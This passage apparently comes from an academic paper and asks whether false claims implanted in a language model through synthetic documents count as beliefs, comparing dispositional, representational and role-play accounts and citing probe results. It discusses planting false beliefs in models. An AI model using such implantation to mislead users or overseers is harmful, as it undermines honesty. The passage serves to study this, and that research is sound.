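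The hardest case for Johnson would be one where the model acts on the claim in every task but a probe can still distinguish it from real knowledge, as happened with two of the five implanted claims about events before the cutoff. On a dispositional account, this is a belief. On a representational account, it depends on what role the difference detected by the probe plays in the model. If removing the difference changes nothing, it may be a harmless trace of the synthetic documents, but if the model uses it to separate the claim from what it treats as true, the claim is something other than a belief. A role-play account predicts that the model will return to the real history in some context, and failing to find such a context is only limited evidence that none exists.
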